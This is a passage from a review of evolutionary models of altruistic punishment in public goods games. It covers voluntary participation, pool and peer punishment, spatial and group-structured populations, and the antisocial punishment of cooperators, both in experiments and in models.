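The time that each strategy holds the population is easy to calculate if mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arises. Traulsen and Hauert put the required mutation rate far below 1/N² in a population of N. The calculation then needs only the chance that one mutant takes over from each kind of resident. With strong selection, where players always copy someone who earns more and never someone who earns less, these chances are:

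| Residents | Cooperator mutant | Defector mutant | Non-participant mutant | Punisher mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | – | 1 | 0 | 1/N |
| Defectors | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Non-participants | 1/2 | 0 | – | 1/2 |
| Punishers | 1/N | 0 | 0 | – |

A single defector among cooperators earns more than they do and always takes over, as does a single non-participant among defectors. Cooperators and punishers can replace each other only by neutral drift, with a chance of 1/N. A lone contributor among non-participants earns the same as they do, so it is as likely to gain a first copy as to disappear. Once it has a copy, it has a partner and is certain to spread. A lone defector among non-participants also earns the same at first, but two defectors earn 0 when they meet, so they die out.

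Let x, y, w and z be the shares of time during which cooperators, defectors, non-participants and punishers hold the population. In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. All mutants are equally likely, so the chances in the table give:

- for defectors, x = y;
- for non-participants, y = w/2 + w/2 = w;
- for punishers, w/2 + x/N = z/N, so z = x(1 + N/2).

The four shares add up to 1, so x(4 + N/2) = 1. Cooperators, defectors and non-participants therefore each make up the population for 2/(N + 8) of the time, and punishers for (N + 2)/(N + 8). With N = 100, that is about 94 per cent of the time for punishers and less than 2 per cent for each of the others. The fee, the fine, r and σ do not affect these shares as long as they leave the order of the payoffs unchanged.

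Without punishers, the same method gives a population of non-participants half of the time, and of cooperators and defectors a quarter of the time each. Without non-participants, the row for defectors contains only zeros, so no mutant can replace them once they have taken over. In a compulsory game that starts with 100 punishers, cooperators replace them after about 200 mutants on average, and defectors usually take over within the next few mutants.

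### Taking over without being stable

The option not to participate does not protect an established population of punishers. Universal punishment is still only neutrally stable, so cooperators drift in and defectors follow. The option does affect what happens after punishers lose the population. In a population of 100, a period of punishment lasts, on average, until about 300 mutants have appeared. Punishers return about 18 mutants after losing the population, typically after two rounds of the cycle.

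Punishers last about 3/μ generations whatever the population size N, where a generation is N updates and μ is the chance that an update is a mutation. A larger population produces more mutants per generation, but each cooperator has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over, so the two effects cancel. Recovery takes about 18 mutants at any population size, and a larger population produces them sooner, so the punishers' share of the time rises with N.

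The figure of 94 per cent also depends on strong selection. Hauert and colleagues used a rule with weaker selection, under which a defector takes over from cooperators only 8 per cent of the time, a non-participant takes over from defectors 25 per cent of the time, and a cooperator or punisher takes over from non-participants 7 per cent of the time. Punishers and cooperators still replace each other by drift 1 per cent of the time. Because the population goes round the cycle more slowly but leaves punishment as often as before, the punishers' share falls to 72 per cent. Cooperators have 14 per cent, non-participants 9 and defectors 5. In the compulsory game, defectors still dominate practically all of the time under this rule.

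When selection is very weak, punishers may not need the exit option. *The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier draft of the article, shows that punishers are then the most common type even in the compulsory game if 3(n − r) < n(n − 1)(β − α), where α is the fee and β the fine. The five-player example meets this condition, since 6 is less than 14. If the fee is as large as the fine, for instance because defectors hit back, no group size meets it.

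Punishers also do worse if they try to make participation compulsory themselves. When Hauert and colleagues let them fine non-participants as heavily as defectors, the chance that a punisher takes over from non-participants fell from 7 per cent to half of 1 per cent, because a lone punisher now had to pay to fine everyone else. Punishers dominated the population only 40 per cent of the time.

Whether punishers take over also depends on which strategies the modeller allows, as García and Traulsen (2025) emphasize in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*. All the calculations so far leave out players who punish cooperators.

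### Fowler's stronger claim

Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, first proposed that the freedom to stay out explains punishment, and concluded that punishers "will always come to dominate". His model treats a very large population as one group. Each participant receives b times the share of contributors among the participants, and contributors pay c. Non-participants earn σ, which is less than b − c. Punishers fine defectors and, by a smaller amount, cooperators who do not punish. Fowler proved that a population of punishers is the only one that no rare mutant can invade if the fine on defectors exceeds c.

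Hauert and colleagues object to two of Fowler's assumptions. One is that a single contributor can produce the public good alone. With Fowler's values of b = 3 and c = 1, the first contributor among non-participants earns 2. The other is that punishers can identify and fine cooperators even when nobody defects. In one of his examples, a cooperator in a population of punishers loses 0.2 to these fines. Cooperators and punishers then no longer earn the same payoff, which ends neutral drift between them.

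If a lone contributor earns the full return, its chance of taking over from non-participants rises from one half to 1. The punishers' share becomes (N + 2)/(N + 7), or 95 per cent in a population of 100 instead of 94, so the assumption about a lone contributor's return hardly matters. If punishers can always fine cooperators, the 1/N in the punishers' row of the table above becomes 0, and they hold the population forever. Fowler's stability result therefore depends on the assumption that players can identify those who would refuse to punish, even when there is no one to punish.

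A related objection is that punishers who fine cooperators less heavily might replace those who fine them more. Fowler answers it by letting punishers fine anyone who does not punish non-punishers enough. But this raises the same difficulty, because no one can see a player's reluctance to fine cooperators when there are no cooperators.

Even in Fowler's own model, punishers do not always take over, although a population of punishers is the only evolutionarily stable one. He reports that the cycle continues from some starting points, while a "significant region" of others leads to universal punishment. Hauert and colleagues get a similar result when they correct his two assumptions but keep the very large population. Depending on where it starts, the population either ends up with only punishers and cooperators or cycles endlessly among cooperators, defectors and non-participants. Rare punishers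 cannot invade the cycle because a very large population always has some defectors left, and fining them lowers the punishers' payoff. In a small population, the defectors die out, and a punisher can then be the first to contribute.

Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can enforce any behavior, even burning one's own money. Fowler also concluded that this result does not carry over to groups that players may leave, and this conclusion holds up better. Someone who has to burn a unit ends up with −1 but could have 1 by staying out, so voluntary groups can enforce only rules that leave their members better off than non-participants. This limit does not apply when nobody can leave, and Hauert and colleagues give the preservation of the climate as an example.

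### Paying for punishment in advance

Players can also organize punishment through a common fund, as in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares this pool-punishment with the peer-punishment considered so far. A pool-punisher contributes to the public good and also pays 0.7 into a fund before the game, which adds 0.7 to the fine of every defector in the group. A peer-punisher pays 0.7 after the game for each fine of 0.7 they impose. Groups have five players, with r = 3 and σ = 1, but a contribution now benefits only the other participants. Contributing therefore always lowers a player's own payoff, even in a group of two. The cycle still occurs when mutations are rare, because the first contributors meet only non-participants and each other.

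Pool-punishers pay into the fund even when no one defects, so five of them earn 1.3 each, compared with 2 for five peer-punishers. A cooperator among pool-punishers saves this 0.7, so it takes over with certainty and not just by drift. If the fund punishes only defectors, the population consists of cooperators, defectors or non-participants for two sevenths of the time each, and of pool-punishers for one seventh.

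This changes if the fund also fines those who do not pay into it. Cooperators are then fined even when there are no defectors. A cooperator who joins four pool-punishers saves 0.7 but pays 2.8 in fines. In the limit of rare mutations and strong selection, the population then always consists entirely of pool-punishers. By contrast, Sigmund and colleagues found that punishing non-punishers left the share of peer-punishers at (N + 2)/(N + 8).

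When both kinds of punisher compete, the result depends on whether the fund fines those who do not pay into it. If it does not, peer-punishers dominate a population of 100 about 95 per cent of the time, and pool-punishers less than half of 1 per cent. If it does, pool-punishers eventually take over and stay, even though the population then earns less than it would under peer-punishers. This happens because drift repeatedly displaces established peer-punishers, while nothing displaces established pool-punishers.

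A population of pool-punishers who fine non-payers is also evolutionarily stable against every other strategy in the model. Each member earns 1.3, whereas a lone defector earns 0.2, a lone non-participant 1 and a lone cooperator −0.8. Punishers take over in this case, but they still need the exit option to get started. When participation was compulsory, Sigmund and colleagues found only defectors in the long run.

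Chance also matters here. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods in large populations* reports that in very large populations where players may stay out, either everyone contributes to the punishment fund or the other strategies cycle endlessly without it. Rare pool-punishers could invade the cycle only when players who reward others replaced non-participants.

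*The take it or leave it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* combines voluntary participation with fines imposed by an institution instead of by some of the players. If the fines are large enough to keep defectors out of a population of cooperators, cooperation always becomes established in the long run, however few cooperators there are at the start. Establishing cooperation this way also costs much less than when participation is compulsory. But the model assumes the institution already exists and does not explain where punishers come from.

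### Non-participants who affect the group

All of these models assume that players who stay out have no effect on those who take part. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*. For example, people who choose private health care may shorten the queues in public hospitals, while an expert who leaves a group that shares knowledge makes it less useful to the others. In their model, each non-participant adds a fixed amount to the pot or takes a fixed amount from it, and the participants share the resulting total.

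Song and colleagues use the same values as Hauert and colleagues: groups of five, r = 3, a fee of 0.3 and a fine of 1. Mutations are rare, and players usually but not always copy those who earn more. The results for two values of σ are:

| Payoff for staying out (σ) | Effect of each non-participant on the pot | Share of time held by punishers | Longest-held strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 86% | Punishers |
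| 1 | +1 | 88% | Punishers |
| 1 | −1 | 13% | Non-participants (85%) |
| 0.5 | none | 86% | Punishers |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0% | Defectors (100%) |
| 0.5 | −1 | more than half | Punishers |

When non-participants damage the pot and σ is 1, contributors have trouble getting started. Two contributors in a group with three non-participants produce 6 units but lose 3, so each ends up with 0.5, less than the 1 they would get by staying out. Contributors do better than non-participants only in groups with at least three contributors. A punisher therefore takes over from non-participants only 1.5 per cent of the time, and the population remains stuck with almost nobody taking part. If σ is 0.5, a pair of contributors does just as well as the non-participants, and punishers remain the most common type.

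When non-participants help the group, the cycle can break earlier, at the step where non-participants would replace defectors. Two defectors in a group with three non-participants share a pot of 3 and earn 1.5 each. Averaged over groups with two, three, four and five defectors, a defector earns about 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 for staying out. Defectors are then more likely to replace non-participants than the reverse. They hold the population permanently, so punishers never get the empty groups they need. If each non-participant adds an amount e to the pot, the payoff for staying out, σ, must exceed about 0.6e for the cycle to continue.

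The 100 per cent figure for defectors depends on the assumption that one strategy always wins before the next mutant arrives, which is doubtful here. A rare non-participant does well among defectors, since it gives each of four defectors only 0.25, and rare defectors also do well among non-participants. In a large population, the two would therefore settle into a lasting mixture of about 64 per cent defectors and 36 per cent non-participants. Traulsen and Hauert note that the time until one type wins such a contest grows exponentially with population size. Punishment still fails in the mixture, because a cooperator earns about 0.1 less than a defector, and a punisher earns even less.

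The same problem makes the 88 per cent figure less secure. With σ at 1 and a positive effect of 1, defectors and non-participants would also coexist, with non-participants making up about two thirds of the population. A rare cooperator earns more than either of them, but a rare punisher earns less because it must fine defectors. Punishers would no longer enter on equal terms with cooperators, so their 88 per cent share may depend on mutations being extremely rare.

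Song and colleagues also varied r and σ. With σ at 1, punishers held the population more than half of the time once r reached 2 if non-participants had no effect. They needed an r of only about 1.4 if each non-participant added 1 to the pot, and more than 3 if each took 1 away. When staying out carried a penalty instead of a reward, defectors nearly always won. But if non-participants reduced the pot, defectors left on their own also made a loss, and punishers could survive a penalty of up to about 0.3. The preprint by Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) put this limit at about 0.9, though the other main results are the same in both versions.

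## Punishers in neighbourhoods and competing groups

In the optional game, punishers can start to spread because so few others take part that the first punishers meet only each other. Punishers can also meet each other often if players deal mainly with the same few people. In the compulsory five-player game, punishers spread among defectors only if they make up more than about 31 per cent of a player's likely partners. When players meet at random, punishers must therefore exceed that share of the whole population. When players meet mostly neighbours or fellow group members, a small cluster of punishers can exceed it among themselves even if everyone else defects.

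Labels alone don't have this effect. In *Punishment in bipartite societies*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide a population into two subsets whose members still meet at random, and let contributors fine only the defectors of the other subset. With the payoffs of the five-player example, universal contribution is stable if each subset makes up more than 10 per cent of the population, but universal defection is stable too. If the subsets are equal in size, contributors must make up about 38 per cent of each to spread, more than in an undivided population. Feng and colleagues found more cooperation in the divided population when fines were small relative to fees, probably because contributors there paid for fewer punishments. The model has no second-order free riders, since every contributor punishes.

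### Competition between groups

The best-known model of punishment in competing groups comes from Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, who published it in 2003 as *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment*. *Model 11*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulation, recreates it in code. There are 128 groups. One starts with only punishers and the others with only defectors. Everyone begins each generation with a payoff of 1, and five things then happen:

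- Cooperators and punishers contribute at a cost of 0.2, but fail to do so by mistake 2 per cent of the time.
- Each punisher in a group of n takes 0.8/n from every member who did not contribute, and pays 0.2/n each time.
- Each player looks at another player, who belongs to a different group 1 per cent of the time. The chance of copying that player is the other's payoff divided by the sum of the two payoffs.
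- Groups pair up, and each pair fights with a probability of 1.5 per cent. The group with fewer defections is more likely to win, and the loser becomes a copy of the winner.
- One per cent of players switch to another strategy at random.

Contributing brings no return inside the group in this version. It only helps the group to win fights.

The model works because the payoff disadvantage of punishing shrinks as defectors become rare, while that of contributing does not. A cooperator always earns 0.2 less than an unpunished defector. A punisher earns less than a cooperator by 0.2 times the share of defections in the group, a gap that falls to 0.004 when people defect only by mistake. Under the copying rule, a few defectors in a group of cooperators increase by about 11 per cent per generation, while a few cooperators in a group of punishers increase by about a quarter of 1 per cent.

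Each group fights about once every 67 generations. In that time, payoff differences alone would raise the share of defectors in a group of cooperators from 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent, but the share of cooperators in a group of punishers from 1 per cent to only 1.2 per cent. Fights this rare can therefore preserve groups of punishers but not groups of cooperators.

*Model 11* reports the following results, each from a single run of 2,000 generations. The last column gives the average combined share of cooperators and punishers over the second half of each run.

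| Group size | Conditions | Cooperators and punishers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | as above | 84% |
| 32 | as above | 70% |
| 32 | no punishment | 10% |
| 32 | no fights between groups | 16% |
| 32 | copying from other groups 5% of the time | 42% |

Mutation alone would keep about 9 per cent of players contributing, so without punishment the fights added almost nothing. More copying between groups reduces cooperation because it makes the groups alike, so fights can no longer favour the better ones. *Model 11* also varied the chance of a fight from 0.75 to 3 per cent and the group size from 4 to 64. Cooperation fell as groups grew larger and rose as fights became more frequent. At the highest rate of fights, it lasted even in large groups.

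Punishers do not drive out cooperators in this model. In the run with groups of four, only a slight majority of contributors were punishers, and most groups consisted of a single type. The fee is so small that mutation and chance affect the mix of punishers and cooperators more than payoffs do.

An all-punisher group beats a group of defectors 99 per cent of the time, but the model starts with such a group already in place. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, address this gap by simulating conditions meant to resemble human life in the 100,000 years before farming. They report that people who cooperate and punish were highly likely to spread from small numbers, and that all three types could persist.

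Boyd and Richerson's earlier work raised the problem that punishment can enforce any behavior, useful or not. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* argues that competition between groups selects, among the norms that punishment could maintain, those that benefit the group. This competition need not be violent, since people may also imitate or join successful groups.

The evidence that this happened in human history is mixed. *Model 11* cites findings that groups differ considerably in cooperative behavior, as the theory requires, but also others that people do not reliably learn cooperation from one another. An experiment in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) found that people punished defectors more when groups competed, while punishment of cooperators did not change. This fits the theory, but it shows how people punish today,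 not how the habit spread.

### Patches on a grid

Punishers can also win without fights between groups if players interact only with their neighbours. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (2010), Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues place one player on each square of a large grid. Each player belongs to five groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours, and plays the public goods game in all of them. In each group, a defector loses a quarter of the fine for every punisher, and a punisher loses a quarter of the fee for every defector. Players compare their total payoff with a random neighbour's and usually copy that neighbour if it has earned more.

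The grid starts with a random mixture of four strategies in equal shares: cooperators, defectors, punishers, and defectors who punish other defectors. None of them punishes contributors. The punishing defectors usually die out quickly because they pay both fees and fines.

Defectors do well at first, since everyone still has a mixture of neighbours. But because players copy their neighbours, the remaining cooperators and punishers soon form separate patches with defectors between them. Few punishers then live next to cooperators, so cooperators no longer benefit from punishment by others. Each patch grows or shrinks according to how its members do against defectors. If r is low and the fine is high enough, defectors take over the cooperators' patches, and punishers then take over that ground from the defectors.

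Individual payoffs show how this works. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*, a companion paper, reports that punishers take over the grid when r = 3.5 and the fee and fine are both 0.6. At these values, a cooperator on a straight border earns 7.6 in total and the defector facing it earns 4.9, because the cooperator has more contributors around it. The patch is vulnerable on the inside, where a lone defector earns 14 and its neighbours 11.1, so they soon copy it.

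In a patch of punishers, a lone defector pays 3 in fines and earns 11, while each of its neighbours pays 0.3 in fees and earns 10.8. Punishment cuts the defector's advantage from 2.9 to 0.2, and a fine above 0.64 would reverse it. Along a straight border, fees and fines are equal, so punishers keep the same lead over defectors that cooperators have. Punishers can therefore expand their patch without losing it to defectors inside.

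With the same values in a population that mixes at random, punishers would have to make up three quarters of it to spread, but on the grid they start at one quarter and win. They still need other punishers nearby, because a lone punisher among defectors earns −4.5 while its neighbours earn 1.1.

The outcome depends on the parameters:

- Without punishment, cooperators survive on this grid only if r is above 3.74.
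- At r = 3.5, defectors win if the fine is too small for the fee.
- For most fees up to 0.51, there is a middle range of fines at which punishers and defectors coexist. At higher fees, a small increase in the fine switches the whole grid from defectors to punishers.
- If the fee is below 0.013, punishers may coexist with punishing defectors, who live off the punishers' contributions but help to fine other defectors.

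Helbing and colleagues explain why strategies can coexist over a range of values. When a patch changes size, the curvature of its border changes, and so does the number of friendly neighbours that border players have. This can make up for a small difference in payoffs.

The results can also depend on the size of the grid and the length of the simulation. The companion paper used grids of at least 160,000 players, because a patch may disappear by chance on smaller ones, and ran some simulations for a million rounds. Helbing and colleagues attribute their new findings mainly to such long runs and to a wider search of the parameters than in earlier work, which also used somewhat different copying rules. In other models, punishers adjust their fines to the number of defectors nearby, which further strengthens cooperation on a grid.

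### Why a few defectors help punishers

If the fine is high enough, defectors may disappear while some cooperators are left. Cooperators and punishers then earn the same, and the borders between their patches move at random. Helbing and colleagues found that punishers eventually take over because they are in the majority by the time the defectors have gone. But under neutral drift, a strategy's chance of taking over equals its share of the population. If 60 per cent of players are punishers, cooperators still take over 40 per cent of the time. Hintze and Adami make the related objection that punishers may remain on such a grid for a long time without any advantage, because drift in a large population is slow.

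Mutation changes the competition between punishers and cooperators by bringing defectors back. In the companion paper, a simulation on a grid of 2.56 million players started with 60 per cent punishers and 40 per cent cooperators. Without mutation, the shares hardly changed in 10,000 rounds. With a mutation rate of one in a million, which produces two or three mutants per round, punishers took over far sooner.

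A defector that appears in a patch of cooperators spreads, because r is too low for cooperators to resist, but one that appears in a patch of punishers does not. When the spreading defectors reach the punishers, the punishers replace them, so each new defector can turn part of the cooperators' territory into punishers' territory. Defectors increase for a while and then nearly vanish, because no cooperators are left to exploit.

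In a population that mixes at random, punishers lose share to non-punishing cooperators each time defectors arrive. This doesn't happen on the grid, because the cooperators there are too far from the punishers to benefit from the punishment.

Mutation helps punishers only when it is rare. With a fee and a fine of 0.6, punishers remained dominant up to a mutation rate of about one in a thousand. At rates of about one in a hundred and above, defectors spread over nearly the whole grid, because mutants kept breaking up the patches. Higher fines raise the mutation rate that punishers can withstand. Hauert and colleagues' simulations of randomly mixing players used a rate of one in a hundred, which is too high for punishers on the grid.

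### Hysteresis and the size of the first group

Punishers need a large enough initial group to spread. This also explains the hysteresis Hintze and Adami found, in which established cooperation survived at values of r too low for it to start. With the fee and fine they used, players who always punish can spread among defectors only if their share exceeds 1.2 − r/5, which is 60 per cent at r = 3, 40 per cent at r = 4 and 20 per cent at r = 5.

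When r rises slowly, a population of defectors keeps defecting until a group of that size forms by chance. Hintze and Adami compare this with water that stays liquid below its freezing point until a large enough crystal forms.

They also tested the role of punishment directly by fixing the probability of punishing at five levels between 0 and 1. The value of r at which cooperation became more common than defection closely followed the predicted value of 5 minus four times that probability. With more punishment, the switch from defection to cooperation as r increased also became more abrupt.

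The first group of punishers forms more easily when players interact with their neighbours. Hintze and Adami note that on a grid, cooperation appears at r = 2 if punishment is effective and reduces the punisher's payoff only slightly, whereas in their own randomly mixing population it began to appear at about r = 3.5. On a grid, players who copy a punisher live next to it, so a few punishers can form a patch where most neighbours are punishers, even if punishers are rare in the population.

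### A taste for punishing

Punishers can gain even from groups that form at random and soon break up, provided that other players adjust to the group they are in. Herold (2010) shows this in *Carrot or Stick* for a game between a proposer and a responder. In one example, helping costs the proposer 1 and gives the responder 5, and a responder who receives no help can pay 1 to take 2 from the proposer. Responders evolve a taste for punishing, while proposers do what pays. Herold calls this setup a haystack model, after Maynard Smith's example of mice that spend the summer in separate haystacks and mix again at harvest.

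Proposers know how many of their group's responders have a taste for punishing, but not which ones, and they help if more than half do. In a group with five responders, three punishers are enough to make every proposer help, so nobody has to punish. With one or two punishers, proposers don't help, and the punishers lower their own payoffs by punishing them.

Punishers never do better than the self-interested responders in their own group. Their advantage is that they are more likely to be in a group where proposers help. If exactly two of the other four responders are punishers, the fifth responder decides the outcome and gains 5 by being a punisher. If fewer than two are, a punisher loses 1. When x is the share of punishers in the population, the taste for punishing spreads if

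5 · 6x²(1 − x)² > (1 − x)⁴ + 4x(1 − x)³.

Punishers take over entirely when their share, x, starts above about 21 per cent and vanish when it starts below, because each additional punisher makes it less likely that the others will have to punish. The starting share they need rises with group size, from 9 per cent in groups with three responders to 32 per cent in groups with nine.

Universal punishment is more stable here than in the public goods game, where cooperators can drift in. A self-interested responder among punishers sometimes ends up in a group where one more punisher would have persuaded the proposers to help, and so earns less on average. This disadvantage is small when self-interested responders are rare, only about 0.003 when they make up 1 per cent of responders. If proposers also failed to help by mistake 1 per cent of the time, punishers would lose more than that by punishing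 them, and self-interested responders would settle at about 2 per cent. Herold proves more generally that small mistakes change the outcome only slightly. The outcome also changes only slightly if proposers have to learn from experience how their group behaves, provided that groups stay together long enough for them to learn and tastes change slowly compared with how often groups are reshuffled.

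A small number of punishers may get past the threshold if some responders reward helpful proposers. Rewarders bear a cost only when proposers help, which happens in few groups while rewarders are rare. They can therefore invade a population of self-interested responders, but they cannot take over because the cost of rewarding grows as more proposers help. With five responders per group, and a reward that costs 1 and is worth 2 to the proposer, they settle at about 77 per cent. Rewarders make proposers help just as punishers do, so a few punishers can then enter, and they eventually replace both the rewarders and the self-interested responders. Herold proves that this happens from any mixture containing all three types if the cost of punishing is low enough and a technical condition on the group size and payoffs holds.

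Sawa (2022), in *The Evolution of Preferences in a Haystack Model with Finite Populations*, studied which type prevails in the long run if mutations are rare and the population is large but finite. With payoffs close to those of the example, punishers prevail in groups with up to 17 responders, and self-interested responders prevail in groups with 18 or more. Without rewarders, self-interested responders prevail even in groups with 16 responders.

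This long run may never arrive. With 16 responders per group and a population of about 1,000, Sawa's figures imply that roughly one mutant in four billion starts a change from universal self-interest, and one in 500 billion a change from universal punishment. The population therefore stays where it began for any realistic length of time.

Sawa also found that harsher punishments can make punishers less secure. In one example with 16 responders per group, punishers prevail if the only available punishment lowers the proposer's payoff by 1.01, but not if responders can also choose to lower it by 1.2 or 1.7 at the same loss to themselves. Punishers of all three kinds get the same payoff when everyone helps, so the population can drift from mild punishers to harsh ones. Harsh punishment keeps proposers helping with fewer punishers, which leaves room for more responders who never punish and makes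 it easier for them to take over.

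## Punishment aimed at cooperators

The responders in Herold's game and the punishers in the public goods game act only against players who fail to cooperate. No player in the models so far can punish another for contributing. If people do punish contributors, punishers may succeed in these models because the rules prevent everyone else from punishing.

### Experiments in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token invested. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone invested everything and 20 if no one did.

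The groups played with and without punishment. When punishment was possible, players saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Nobody learned who had punished them.

Herrmann and colleagues called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. It occurred in all 16 cities, but in very different amounts, with the least in Boston and the most in Muscat. In some cities, people punished those who gave as much as they did, or more, just as harshly as those who gave less. The punishment of low contributors varied much less. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, show what this did to cooperation:

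| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions were generally lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90).

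Revenge explains part of the punishment aimed at cooperators. Players who had been punished in one round punished contributors more in the next, an effect that was clear in seven cities. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging.

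The definition of antisocial punishment is broader than the term suggests, because it includes a free rider who punishes another free rider. Low cooperation may be partly a cause of antisocial punishment as well as a result, since cities where people contributed little in the first round, before anyone had punished, later had more of it.

### When every type can punish

Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, gave all players in the optional game the same power to punish. A strategy specifies whether to contribute, defect or stay out and, for each of those choices, whether to punish players who make it. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies.

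Rand and Nowak averaged the long-run population shares over 100,000 random sets of payoffs, with rare mutations. Contributors made up 34 per cent of the population without punishment. Their share rose to 87 per cent when contributors could punish defectors and no other punishment was allowed, and fell back to 34 per cent when all 24 strategies were allowed. Contributors had a majority in fewer than 2 per cent of the cases.

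Punishment can protect any strategy from the one that would otherwise replace it. Defectors replace cooperators, non-participants replace defectors, and cooperators replace non-participants. Cooperators can stop this cycle by fining defectors, but defectors can also stop it by fining non-participants, and non-participants can stop it by fining cooperators.

The earlier calculation for strong selection and rare mutations can also be used to find the effect on the long-run shares. Suppose that each of the three types has a non-punishing version and a version that fines the type that could otherwise invade it. In the five-player example, a lone non-participant among defectors who fine it ends with a payoff of −3, while the defectors earn about 0. A lone contributor among non-participants who fine it also ends with −3, while they earn about 1. Only neutral drift can therefore replace any of the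 three punishing versions, and each non-punishing mutant of the same type has a 1/N chance of taking over.

Let x be the share of time that the population consists entirely of non-punishing cooperators. Equating arrivals and departures gives shares of x for non-punishing defectors and 2x for non-punishing non-participants. The shares are (N + 1)x for punishing cooperators, (N + 1)x for punishing defectors and (N + 2)x for punishing non-participants. The six shares add up to (3N + 8)x, so the two types of cooperator together account for (N + 2)/(3N + 8) of the time. This is 33 per cent in a population of 100, compared with 96 per cent when only cooperators can punish.

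Rand and Nowak conclude that punishing is self-interested, because any strategy that gives it up becomes easier to replace. Everyone would earn more if nobody punished. They found high cooperation only where r was large and punishment was too weak to protect anyone. Where more than 65 per cent were contributors, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall. In the compulsory game, defectors who punish contributors were always the most common type.

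Someone may stay out of a group and still punish its contributors. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) gives a political example, in which members of the public do nothing to defend democratic institutions and penalize those who do. Rand and Nowak also tested the idea in two online experiments. People who preferred a fixed payoff to joining a group contributed less when they had to take part, and they punished high contributors more. This links opting out and punishing contributors in the same people, but Rand and Nowak accept that it does not prove that the two behaviors evolved together in optional games.

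### Leaving non-participants alone

García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, replied that cooperation can still prevail when only players who take part in the group can punish. Defectors may then fine contributors, but non-participants can neither fine others nor be fined.

The same calculation shows that this rule restores the earlier result completely when mutations are rare. Defectors lose their protection against non-participants, and non-participants lose theirs against contributors. Fining contributors doesn't help defectors, because non-participants replace them anyway. Both halves of the rule are necessary, as the shares for a population of 100 show:

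| Who may punish | Contributors | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Contributors only, against defectors | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| All three types, each against the type that threatens it | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| As above, but non-participants cannot impose fines | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| As above, but non-participants can impose fines and not receive them | 50% | less than 1% | 50% |
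| Participants only, against other participants | 96% | 2% | 2% |

Whether the rule is realistic depends on the situation. Someone who gathers mushrooms alone may be out of the hunters' reach, but a citizen who does not vote still lives among voters. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen argue that an explicit model of how players interact should determine what each can do.

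### Frequent mutation

In the compulsory game without antisocial punishment, frequent random exploration helped cooperation by keeping enough punishers in the population. *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (Hauser, Nowak and Rand, 2014) shows that this effect disappears when exploration also produces players who punish contributors.

The reason is clearest in the extreme case where all choices are random. In the five-player example, if the only types are cooperators, defectors and punishers, each makes up a third of the population, and a defector pays 1.33 in fines on average. A contributor loses 0.4 by contributing and an average of 0.2 in fees, so contributors do better than defectors. If all eight strategies of the compulsory game are equally common, half of the population fines defectors and half fines contributors. Everyone then pays 2 in fines on average,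 and defectors keep their original advantage of 0.4.

Hauser and colleagues simulated a population of 100 using the payoffs from the five-player example and mutation rates of about 1 per cent and above. When every form of punishment was available, selection never favoured contributors in either the compulsory or the optional game. Punishing was a disadvantage when mutations were common.

Hauser and colleagues also tested García and Traulsen's rule and found that it fails once mutations are frequent enough. When all choices are random, players who take part lose about 2.3 each in fines and fees while non-participants lose nothing, so punishment gives players a reason to stay out. The rule therefore supports cooperation when mutations are rare, but the study does not establish the rate at which it stops working.

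These results depend on mutation producing each strategy equally often. In general, among players who do not punish, a cooperator does better than a defector when the share of players who fine defectors exceeds the share who fine contributors by at least (1 − r/n) / [(n − 1)β]. This is the same 10 per cent threshold as in the five-player example, but it now applies to the difference between the two shares. If people who experiment try punishing defectors more often than contributors, as students in Boston might, exploration can still favour cooperation.

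### Groups that form and disperse

Competition between groups also favours punishers less when defectors can punish. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, simulate 500 individuals of four types: cooperators, defectors, punishers, and antisocial punishers, who defect and fine everyone who contributes. Contributing costs 0.1 and produces 0.9, which the group shares. A player fined by everyone else in the group loses 0.5, and a punisher who fines everyone else pays 0.1. For a set number of generations, groups grow according to their members' payoffs. Everyone then mixes, 1 per cent of individuals mutate, and new groups form at random.

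Powers and colleagues first put all 500 individuals in a single group, which removes competition between groups. If the four types start equally common, both kinds of contributor disappear except for new mutants. Antisocial punishers settle at about 40 per cent, well below the share of defectors who don't punish, because they give up some of their own payoff to punish those mutants.

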